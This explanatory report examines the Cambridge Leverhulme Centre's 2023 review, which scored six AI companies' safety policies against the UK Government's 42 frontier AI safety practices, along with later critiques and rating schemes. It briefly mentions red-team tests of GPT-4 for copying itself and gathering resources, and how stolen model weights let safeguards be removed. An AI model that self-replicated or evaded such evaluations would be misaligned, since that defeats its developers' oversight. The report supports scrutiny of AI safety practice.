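# The Cambridge Leverhulme Centre's 2023 review of AI company safety policies

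## What the UK government asked of AI companies before the Bletchley summit

On 31 October 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the Cambridge review, a short assessment of six AI companies' written safety policies. Fifteen researchers led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh compared each policy with the 42 safety practices in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which came out four days before the review. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues reported in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023) that no company scored above 82% and several scored far lower.

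The University of Cambridge launched the centre with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust to explore the opportunities and challenges that AI brings humanity, according to the university's page *The AI Summit was a promising start*. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-founded the centre, according to the university's profile *Sean O hEigeartaigh*. He directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term impacts of AI that the centre runs with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

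### The request and the replies

Both the policies and the list of practices came out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit was about frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, reported that formal talks with other countries and some AI developers had begun on 4 September. The third of the summit's five objectives was to settle what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.

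Donelan's statement does not mention asking companies for their policies, but the request went out that month. Google DeepMind (2023) opened its submission by recalling that the Secretary of State had asked in September, and later referred to "the questions in your letter". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) notes that the company had also given its answers in a letter of 5 October, the earliest dated reply. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, dates Meta's submission (2023) to 20 October and those of Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) to 26 October.

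On 27 October, six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their submissions, and the government paper appeared the same day. AGORA dates a seventh submission, from Inflection (2023), to 30 October, one day before the Cambridge review, which omits it. Inflection was probably late to respond rather than late to be invited, since Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, counted it among seven companies that the government had asked.

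The summit drew about 150 representatives. According to the UK Government's summary from the chair, a number of countries and the developers agreed there that states should take a lead in testing next-generation models before release. A week later, the minister Paul Scully described the companies' policies as a response to the government's list of practices in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That account doesn't fit the dates, because the companies were answering a September letter and Anthropic had sent its answers 22 days before the list came out.

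### Seven areas or nine

Google DeepMind wrote that the letter had asked about "7 areas of safety and responsibility". Anthropic and Microsoft both counted nine, as did the UK Government on the page where it collected the submissions, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023).

The government almost certainly asked about nine areas. Google DeepMind's submission covers all nine under eight headings, because one heading combines vulnerability reporting with monitoring for misuse. (An additional heading, "AI for Good", matches none of the government's areas.) The submission's cross-references also seem to come from a draft that treated those two subjects separately. They point to section 5 for monitoring after release and section 6 for security, which would be correct only if vulnerability reporting had its own section. Meta's headings follow that same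 order.

The figure seven may come from how the government built its list. The government paper lists the first area, responsible capability scaling, separately. Six more cover subjects on which leading companies had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. These make seven without the two "additional" areas the government then proposed, on misuse and on training data. This explanation is only a guess, because Google DeepMind also answered on the two additional areas.

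### The 42 practices

Under each area the government paper has a numbered set of practices. The two additional areas come last.

| Area | Practices | What a company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Decide in advance how much risk is too much, and how to act on reaching that point |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, with help from outsiders |
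| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Inform governments, users and the public about models, risks and incidents |
| Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | Guard models, data and buildings against hackers, thieves and disloyal staff |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Work on watermarks and other means of recognising AI output |
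| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Study the risks, build defensive tools and publish the results |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Watch for harmful use, filter requests and outputs, and be able to withdraw a model |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data, remove dangerous material and let outsiders inspect it |
| **Total** | **42** | |

Responsible capability scaling means setting in advance the risk thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards or pause. A company following the seven practices would assess a model's risks before building it. It would then set thresholds, such as an increase in the risk of cyberattack or fraud that it would not accept from a released model. It would commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, check how much risk remained with them in place, and adjust them to the stage of release, from internal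 use to open-sourcing, which is irreversible. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would need to be prepared to stop training or cut off users. The last two practices are to share the details with governments and other developers, and to hold people inside the company accountable, with some outside verification.

The government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that the science of testing models was too new to produce a set of tests that would reliably catch every risk. To partly address this, it proposed a margin of safety, with lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early.

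One of the six companies, Anthropic, had already published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI was still drafting its own and preferred the name Preparedness Framework, reasoning that a model can become far more capable without becoming much larger, for example through better algorithms. Such policies became common only after sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

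The second area covers two kinds of testing, model evaluations and red teaming. Model evaluations are measurements that others can repeat, such as benchmarks. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to break or misuse a system to learn how an attacker might. The government's examples of what to look for include code that exploits software flaws, skill at deceiving people, and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also wanted independent evaluators to test models, especially before release. OpenAI had done this with GPT-4, giving early access before release to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own.

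Security, the largest area, is partly about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. OpenAI reported that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Meta offered its Llama 2 model for download under its own licence, and its promises of tight access controls applied to unreleased weights.

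The government wrote its six practices on misuse for models that users reach through an API, an interface to a model that stays on computers the developer controls. This lets the developer filter requests, ban users or return to an earlier version. The government acknowledged that a developer loses many of these methods once it releases the model's weights, though it can still try to enforce its licence. It also granted that releasing low-risk models openly lets more people examine them for flaws.

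Some of the practices would have required companies to disclose much more than was usual in 2023. Under model reporting, a developer would explain to the relevant authorities, before training began, why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk, and would describe the data and computing power it meant to use. Under data controls, it would let outside auditors examine its training data, perhaps through a synthetic copy without the sensitive parts. The government demanded much less on watermarks. It asked companies to research and explore them, and admitted that every known method of marking AI output could be evaded.

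The 42 practices vary in size and are often very general. One reads, in full, "Conduct research to advance AI safety." Ten possible topics follow, from the inner workings of models to online fraud, with no indication of how much research would be enough. Another practice, admitting external evaluators, comes with eight separate suggestions, including that evaluators should have sufficient time and should see versions of the model without its safeguards. Some practices also overlap, with sharing the details of risk assessments with governments appearing under both capability scaling and model reporting.

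Soares thought most of the government's requests were reasonable but found some things "glaringly missing", particularly independent risk assessments. The government paper does recommend outside evaluation of models, and it names independent audits as one example of external verification. But it doesn't devote a separate practice to having an outside body judge the overall risk of a company's plans, which seems to be what Soares wanted.

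### The official standing of the list

The government was careful not to present the 42 practices as a standard. It called the paper "a potential menu" for a very small number of cutting-edge companies and told readers not to treat it as policy "that must be enacted". It recommended no particular combination of practices and left each company to judge which ones applied to it. Some practices were already in use at some companies, while academics and campaigners were only considering others. The government warned that a few might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

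In its press release of the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government said more bluntly that safety best practices "have not yet been established" for frontier AI. This is in tension with the Cambridge review, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called the 42 items best practices that companies "should be following".

The reviewers did have some excuse. The government also offered the paper as a guide to what good policy might look like, and wanted it to help people "understand, interpret and compare" the companies' policies, as the Cambridge group went on to do. Officials also used the phrase "best practice" loosely. In the press release they wrote of encouraging companies to share best practice, and Scully told Parliament in November that the UK had published the list for that purpose. Comparing companies against the list therefore fit its stated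 purpose, but treating every item on it as an obligation did not.

The UK Government also shared the paper with the companies before publishing it, as it disclosed in the acknowledgements. There it also thanked ten outside contributors, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, for comments and suggestions. It did not give the date when it shared the paper with the companies.

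The wording of the submissions is weak evidence of when the companies saw the government paper. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a section on "priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks", whereas the government paper has "Prioritising research on risks posed by AI". The three companies presumably took their phrase from Donelan's letter. Either they saw the paper too late to rework their answers, or they saw it in time and left the headings alone. Anthropic's headings follow the paper closely, but its web page went up three weeks after its letter, and the company could have revised them in between.

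## How the Cambridge review scored six companies, and what it found

The government paper and the six companies' submissions came out on a Friday, and the Cambridge reviewers published their scores the following Tuesday. In that time they had to make 252 judgements, one for each company on each of 42 practices. They called the result a rapid review and invited criticism of it.

### Fifteen scorers and 84 points

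Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues gave a company 2 points for each practice that its submission met, 1 point if the submission "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not. The maximum total was 84. They converted the totals to percentages and gave an A for 90% or more, then B, C, D and E in steps of ten percentage points, and an F below 50%. They also put the scoring spreadsheet online so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

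The scorers judged how clearly each submission matched a practice, so a company got no credit for a precaution it took but didn't write down, and could get full marks for something it promised but never did.

Nine of the 15 scorers signed the review. Besides Ó hÉigeartaigh, they were Yaqub Chaudhary, Jeffrey Ladish, Yolanda Lannquist, Alexandru Marcoci, Tim Schreier, Jaime Sevilla, Zach Stein-Perlman and Mónica Alejandra Ulloa Ruiz. The other six stayed anonymous. The reviewers described the group's expertise only collectively, as a mix of Oxford and Cambridge researchers, experts on AI regulation, and people working on forecasting, language model security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). They printed no affiliations beside the nine names and no declarations of interest, so readers can't tell from the review whether any scorer had ties to a company under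 review, though they could look up the nine who were named.

According to the review, every score was "independently assigned and checked by at least two separate people". That could mean that two people scored each practice without seeing each other's marks, or that one person scored it and another looked it over. The first would be a much better check. The review contains no measure of how often the scorers agreed and no account of how they settled differences.

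### What the reviewers took from the IDEA protocol

The reviewers wrote that other expert elicitations had inspired their method. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' independent judgements. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, is the first of five works in the reviewers' footnote. It describes one such procedure, IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, which officials often have to make before anyone has good data. Bonnie Wintle, who co-wrote the guide, also belonged to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

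In an IDEA exercise, a coordinator first recruits a varied group of experts, ideally 10 to 20. Hemming and Burgman (2018) explain in *Who to Trust?* that one distinguished expert isn't enough, because years of experience, reputation and self-confidence do not predict who will answer an uncertain question well. Each expert then privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess, and usually states how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from fixing on their best guess. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of the differences to expose misread questions and missed evidence. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus. The experts then make a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these estimates, usually by averaging them, and reports the result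 alongside the individual answers.

The discussion can change a group's estimate considerably. In one exercise that Hemming and colleagues report, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one guessed 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

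The Cambridge reviewers reported two of these ingredients, a varied group and independent scoring. They said "opportunities for discussion" were helpful in such exercises, but did not say that their own scorers had any. They described no second round and no rule for combining scores that differed, and they did not ask for ranges. Scorers could express doubt only by giving a 1-point "maybe", which was also the score for a clear sentence that described half of the practice. A vague sentence that might describe the whole practice therefore got the same score.

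The Cambridge group could hardly have run the full protocol in the time they had. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to put at most 20 to 30 questions to one group. Their method also relies for its accuracy on many people answering the same question, whereas the Cambridge group spread 15 people over 252 judgements, with at least two on each.

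A more basic problem is that Hemming and colleagues designed the protocol for quantities and probabilities, and they exclude value judgements. Unlike an estimate of starfish numbers, a judgement that a few paragraphs from Amazon "maybe" meet a loosely worded practice on accountability can't be checked against a later count. Agreement between scorers is the closest this kind of exercise can come to a test of accuracy, so the review is weaker for omitting it.

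### The scores

The reviewers reported percentages, not points. The points in the table are inferred from those percentages, assuming that scorers awarded only whole points, in which case each percentage fits just one total out of 84.

| Company | Score | Grade | Points | Did well on | Lost most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | 69 | Capability scaling | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | 63 | Most areas, fairly evenly | Capability scaling |
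| Microsoft | 75% | C | 63 | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | 62 | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | 49 | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting |
| Meta | 48% | F | 40 | Research on risks | Security and misuse |

One point is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If one scorer had read one sentence more generously, the three would have tied, so their order isn't meaningful. Anthropic's 6-point lead and the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Amazon are more reliable.

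The headline finding, that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, is a loose reading of the scores, because the percentage is a share of points and a "maybe" earns half marks. Anthropic's 69 points could come from 34 practices met, one "maybe" and seven failures, or from 27 practices met and 15 "maybes", so it fully met between 64% and 81% of the list. The range for Meta is far wider. Its 40 points could come from 20 practices met and 22 failed, or from one practice met, 38 "maybes" and three failures.

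Giving every practice the same 2 points also gave more weight to those of the nine areas that officials had divided into more practices. Security, with eight practices, was worth 16 points, while informing governments, users and the public about models was worth 6. Being prepared to halt a training run counted as much as exploring a database of AI outputs. The UK Government had stated that its list was in no order of importance, so equal weights were a natural default for a quick exercise, but they are still a judgement about what matters, which the reviewers did not defend.

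### What separated the companies

All three companies in the middle lost the most points on responsible capability scaling, which was worth 14. Anthropic did particularly well there because its RSP was already public. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. It placed the company's current models at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give no useful help beyond what a search engine offers. Level 3 begins where a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4. It committed to pause if its models' abilities outran the safety procedures for their level.

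The reviewers marked down Google DeepMind because it was still preparing its policy, although it had described the system it was exploring in some detail. Staff would assign a model to a risk category before training, based on its projected performance and with some margin for error. During training, they would check that the model was not far exceeding the projection. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. The reviewers gave no rule for scoring a plan, so two careful people could reasonably have disagreed over whether to choose "maybe" or "fails".

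The reviewers were harsher on Microsoft, writing that it "simply refers to" OpenAI's unfinished policy. That understates what Microsoft submitted. Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds, and that any model reaching one went to a joint Deployment Safety Board before release. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them on GPT-4. Microsoft also asked for its submission to be read together with OpenAI's. Still, the submission did not deserve full marks. Microsoft did not state the thresholds, and crossing one led to a review, whereas the government wanted companies to set specific safeguards in advance and stop preparations if those safeguards were not ready.

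The reviewers could not tell whether OpenAI's upcoming policy would include thresholds set in advance, extra safeguards at each one or preparations to pause. They also rated OpenAI's security slightly below that of other companies. They praised Microsoft's security but wanted more protection for model weights, such as requiring several people to authorise access. They also praised Google DeepMind for requiring teams that want data for research, including for training frontier models, to apply to a dedicated data team.

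Amazon's submission was short. The reviewers found that it did not mention model cards (standard summaries of a model's uses and limits) or commit to third-party audits (examinations by an independent body with access to non-public information). Amazon also did not consider sharing more information with governments, an area where no company did particularly well.

The reviewers gave two examples of practices that no company met: inviting outsiders to assess training data, and preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. Google DeepMind touched on the second by listing tracking of a model's deployments "in a way that enables rollbacks", but only as something it might recommend for riskier models in future.

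All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety". The reviewers took this as a sign that the practice was too broad, and suggested that the government tighten it in later editions.

### What the reviewers recommended

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded that all six companies needed to do more, and that publishing policies on capability scaling was the priority. They thought even Anthropic should share more with outside auditors and governments. They hoped that comparing companies in public would encourage a "race to the top", and they took the results as evidence that regulation was needed to ensure best practices.

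The scores support the call for more disclosure much better than the call for regulation. They show gaps in what companies had written four days after the list came out, which is far too early to know whether the companies would fill those gaps unprompted. The case for regulation needs a further argument about what happens when companies are left to themselves.

In an article for the University of Cambridge after the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for regulation. He cited the review but based his case mainly on the technology. He argued that AI systems are opaque, that some of their abilities are discovered only months after release, and that they become more powerful with each increase in data and computing. With technology this powerful, he wrote, "we cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation". He wanted regulators to have the expertise and legal power to intervene at every stage of development,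 as they do with new medicines, rather than only approve finished systems. He also argued that national regulators would have to work together, that China had to take part, and that later summits should include the Global South, since most of the world had been absent from Bletchley.

The case for having an outside body check the companies' work doesn't depend on the scores. A reader could accept it and still think every company deserved an A for its paperwork.

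### Objections to the design

The companies wrote their answers before the list was public, but the reviewers scored them against it. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* submission reproduces the government's question on capability scaling. The government asked for "any draft or enacted policy documents" on how the company managed increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which it would consider further deployment or development unsafe. It did not ask there, for example, about assessing the risk left over after safeguards, yet the reviewers scored companies on this because it was on the list. The wording of the request may also explain why no company met one of the practices. Meta and Google DeepMind both wrote headings about "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", presumably the government's phrase, and a company asked how it monitors misuse might well not think to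 describe how it would withdraw a model.

According to the reviewers, Anthropic seems to have taken "data input controls" to mean only its users' data, so it wrote nothing about how it collected, audited or cleaned its training data. Those three practices were together worth 6 points. If Anthropic scored zero on all three because of the misunderstanding, and would otherwise have received full marks, its total would have been 89% instead of 82%, just short of an A.

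The companies did, however, have fair warning on the most heavily criticised area, since the question was explicitly about when they would stop. Other companies also understood the data question. Meta, which came last overall, reported how much text it had used to train Llama 2 and which kinds of website it had left out. The companies had seen the government paper at some point before its publication. Scoring silence as failure gives them a reason to publish more, since outsiders can only assess what companies choose to publish. But the scores don't show what companies did without reporting it. Anthropic's zero on data audits means that it had not described any, though it may have been doing them.

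A harder problem is that the reviewers treated a list of optional practices as a standard. The scoring had no "not applicable" option, so a company with a sound reason for leaving out a practice scored the same as one that had never considered it. Google DeepMind gave such a reason when it wrote that its planned methods were unlikely to be needed for the models of the time.

The ranking is fair, since comparing policies was one of the list's stated purposes and the government called it the world's first overview of its kind. But even a score of 100% would not show that a company was safe, and a score of 82% does not mean that a company is close to safe. Nate Soares, who read the policies at the same time, thought none of them was close to adequate.

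Meta has the most specific complaint, because the government wrote its misuse practices for models behind an API, and Meta let people download Llama 2. Meta could not filter these users' requests or remove the model from their machines, but the reviewers still scored it on the same six misuse practices as the other companies, worth 12 points in total. They knew this was contentious, and in their comments on Meta they quoted the government's paragraph on the advantages and drawbacks of open release.

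Still, Meta chose to release its model that way and lost those controls as a result, so a score that ignored the loss would have been too generous. Meta also ran its own AI assistants in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, where it could do everything the government suggested. Its entire answer on misuse was "See response above", which referred to a section on feedback tools and addresses for reporting problems. It repeated much the same passage about its White House commitments in four of its nine answers, and it named no threshold under capability scaling.

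Meta would still score below OpenAI if the six misuse practices were removed from the test. Even if Meta had earned no points on those practices, its 40 points would be out of 72, giving it at most 56%. OpenAI would have at least 69%, even if it had earned every misuse point.

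## Evidence from reading and scoring written policies

### Two more readings of the same submissions

On the day the Cambridge scores came out, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray ranked the same six companies in a commentary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. Neither used a scoring sheet. Soares skimmed the submissions and filled gaps with what he already knew about the companies, while Gray read them more closely.

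| Company | Cambridge review | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1= |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 1= |
| Google DeepMind | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 2= | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three readings put Meta last and Amazon next to last, with Anthropic first or tied for first. They differ on the three companies that the Cambridge reviewers placed within a point of each other. The agreement is some evidence that the top and bottom of the Cambridge ranking don't depend on its points system. It isn't fully independent evidence, because Soares and Gray printed the Cambridge order beside their own and so had seen it before they published. The readers could also agree about the policies and still be wrong about the companies that wrote them.

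Both men rated OpenAI well above Google DeepMind, while the Cambridge reviewers scored it one point lower. Gray credited OpenAI with admitting that current methods of aligning AI will fail once systems are much smarter than the people supervising them. He thought OpenAI's plan to solve this within four years was "wildly unrealistic", but liked that the company had made a prediction that could turn out false. The government's list of practices did not include this kind of candour.

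Soares at first ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind, which he thought was steering the subject towards short-term problems of bias. Gray replied that Google DeepMind's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas. Google DeepMind had said it would watch for models that could help build a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned biological, nuclear or other catastrophes. Soares then changed his ranking. The exchange resembles the discussion stage of a structured expert elicitation. Unlike with the Cambridge scores, readers can see which argument changed the result.

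Soares would have given all six companies an F. He believes that any technical work towards smarter-than-human AI currently carries an unacceptable risk, so he would fail any policy that allows a company to keep scaling up its models. He wanted developers to pause by default and list the conditions that would force them to go further. Instead, the companies scaled by default and gave vague conditions for stopping. Someone who doesn't share his view of the danger has no reason to accept the F. But his grade doesn't conflict with the Cambridge percentages, because he judged whether the policies were good, while the Cambridge reviewers judged whether they matched a list.

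Gray's complaint is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any view about catastrophe. He wrote that "there isn't actually much to evaluate" unless a company disputes the question or gives a plainly foolish answer. A reader can't tell which company is safer from what each offered people who report flaws. One offered up to $15,000, another up to $20,000, and a third gave no figure, so it might have offered more or less.

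He also noticed that Google DeepMind, in describing how it monitored AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, wrote about using the logs to count benefits to researchers but not about checking whether anyone was designing harmful proteins. A scorer looking for signs of monitoring could easily have given credit for that passage. Gray concluded that a meaningful evaluation would have to include companies' track records and their other statements. Soares proposed a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing, so that the public would not have to rely on the companies' own claims.

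### A closer reading of the top-ranked policy

In March 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined more closely Anthropic's policy on capability scaling, which the Cambridge reviewers had rated the best of the six. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) used the 27 specific recommendations under the government's seven practices in that area. Each researcher picked six that seemed essential, meaning that any policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. The group kept the eight that at least half of them had picked and treated two as one, leaving seven. They then compared Anthropic's RSP with these seven in prose, without scores.

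The researchers found a good deal to praise. Anthropic had promised to test models during training every three months and after every fourfold increase in computing power. The researchers also wanted other companies to copy its commitment to pause. In places Anthropic committed to a result, such as tests that come back negative for a dangerous ability, which is stronger than promising only to run the tests.

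The thresholds were much less satisfactory. Level 3 depended on what counted as a substantial increase in misuse risk, and level 4 was tentatively defined as the point when AI became "the primary source of risk in a major area", such as biological weapons. Experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached either level, and the government had asked for thresholds specific enough to prevent such disagreement.

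Anderson-Samways and colleagues then tried to work out how much risk the level 4 threshold implied. Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, which the researchers took as Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, the maximum tolerated risk ranges from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the higher limit in 1991 and later cut it tenfold. The lower one is the Czech limit for hazardous facilities.

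The researchers used a 2017 estimate that the risk of a biological attack on that scale, with no AI involved, is above 1 in 100 a year. AI would become the primary source of risk only once it added about as much danger as everything else combined. Level 4 would therefore start when AI misuse also carried a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the most lenient industrial limit of 1 in 10,000. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested starting level 4 within the industrial range instead, and level 3 at a risk 100 times lower.

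The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. An industrial limit normally applies to a plant with its safety equipment running, while the researchers applied their figures to a model's risk before safeguards. Stronger safeguards become compulsory at level 4, but a model just below it would still have the level 3 safeguards, which would lower its real risk. Nobody knew by how much, though, and a hundredfold reduction is a lot to expect from safeguards that Anthropic was still preparing.

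A threshold defined relative to other dangers also changes when those dangers change. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI misuse would have to become ten times as dangerous as before to reach level 4. A model could also reach level 4 without becoming more dangerous if the non-AI risk fell far enough. Estimates of the baseline differ, so a less scrupulous company could choose a high one and report that its model fell below the threshold. The researchers therefore recommended limits on the absolute risk that AI adds.

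The review found two other large gaps. The government wanted companies to inform the authorities when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic's RSP mentioned consulting governments only in an extreme emergency, where a bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling recklessly and Anthropic wanted to loosen its own restrictions in response. Anthropic also promised external audits only from level 4. At level 3, outside experts would help design some of the tests, but Anthropic did not commit to having anyone outside the company verify the results.

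None of this contradicts Anthropic's first place in the Cambridge ranking. Scorers gave each practice one of three marks, so they could record that Anthropic had set thresholds and that most of its rivals had not. The marks did not account for the level of a threshold, so one set at a risk of 1 in 100 could earn the same 2 points as one set at 1 in a million. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read closely enough to detect that difference, but they covered only one company and one of the government's nine areas.

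### Criticism of the government's list

Anderson-Samways and colleagues accepted the government's list as a reasonable test, but Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, did not. In *Figuring on Biggering*, written in the week of the summit, he wrote that officials had adopted the companies' view of the problem. AI companies think of scaling as making models bigger and more capable. Stilgoe argued that scale also brings social risks, which depend on how many people use a technology and how heavily they come to rely on it. Facebook with billions of users posed different risks from Facebook in a Harvard dormitory, and thousands of cars changed cities in ways that one car could not.

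He also agreed with Rachel Coldicutt, of the consultancy Careful Industries, that AI developers are poorly placed to judge how risky their own products are. He added that they could even be the worst people to do it, because all their incentives favour delaying a proper assessment. He saw the government's planned AI Safety Institute as a chance to assess the risks properly if it included a much wider range of perspectives.

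His complaint about framing has some support, since Anthropic's RSP came out a month before the government published its list, which began with responsible capability scaling. A company will naturally do well on a test that resembles its own policy. Stilgoe went further and called the risks from advanced AI "imaginary", without giving an argument, so his objection to the list is roughly the opposite of Soares's.

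The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, assessed the list from a position similar to Soares's. Its October 2023 scorecard rated a range of AI governance proposals on 12 yes-or-no questions. The government paper earned five ticks. Four were for not exempting open-source models, large language models or military AI, and for not calling for AI to replace humanity. The fifth was for proposing specific safety measures. The paper got no tick for mandatory third-party audits, numerical limits on risk, or requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before deploying it.

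The institute gave Anthropic's RSP the same row of ticks and crosses. It scored its own proposal generously, with 11 ticks, and faulted a voluntary menu for lacking legal requirements it was never meant to contain. Even so, the missing ticks reflect a real limit of the Cambridge scores, since a company could have earned all 84 points without quantifying the risk it was prepared to accept.

### New ways of scoring

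The next attempts at scoring dealt with some of these weaknesses. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI designed a general method for grading what they called AI safety frameworks, the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had published by then. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them:

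- **Effectiveness:** credibility (whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it) and robustness (whether it allows for uncertainty and failure).
- **Adherence:** feasibility, compliance, and empowerment of the staff who have to carry the policy out.
- **Assurance:** transparency and external scrutiny.

Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. A policy earns an A only if any further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues deliberately separated credibility from current best practice, and allowed that the ideal policy might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify its safety. Soares could have justified his six Fs with this rubric, but not with the Cambridge scoring.

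Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, the organisers average the grades of independent experts, ideally more than 20. A Delphi study adds a workshop and a second round of grading, much as in the IDEA protocol. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and speak to key staff. Some of the criteria seem to need an audit, since readers can rarely tell from a published policy whether the safety team has enough money or can resist pressure from the product team. Alaga and colleagues acknowledged that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart, and that the criteria probably don't deserve equal weight. They graded only made-up frameworks, so the method had not yet been tried on real ones.

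SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in October 2024. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Elon Musk's xAI scored lowest. Anthropic scored highest in the second round, in July 2025, with only 35%, and Meta rose from 14% to 22%, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta the year before.

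Those movements are hard to interpret because SaferAI changed what it counted between the two rounds, though Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the rounds as the same analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explained that the first round covered all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, while the later work covered only the frameworks. Google DeepMind may have lost ground partly because it publishes a lot of research, which no longer counted. The company objected that SaferAI had not taken all its safety efforts into account.

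Stelling and colleagues produced the fullest version of SaferAI's method, scoring 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 results, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, which makes their study far more open than the Cambridge review. The scoring was still not blind, since one researcher scored each criterion first and two others then reviewed the score. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, but readers may want to discount G42's place a little.

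In the latest version, from April 2026, the scores run from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Some company has already put each of those commitments in writing, which suggests that the criteria are not simply impossible to meet. But commitments may be easier to write than to keep. The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may give up little by promising a lot.

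The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could copy these arrangements. Even the combined best practices would earn only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, perhaps because good methods don't exist yet. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk it had not already listed.

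### Why the newer scores are so much lower

All six companies from the Cambridge review are among the 12.

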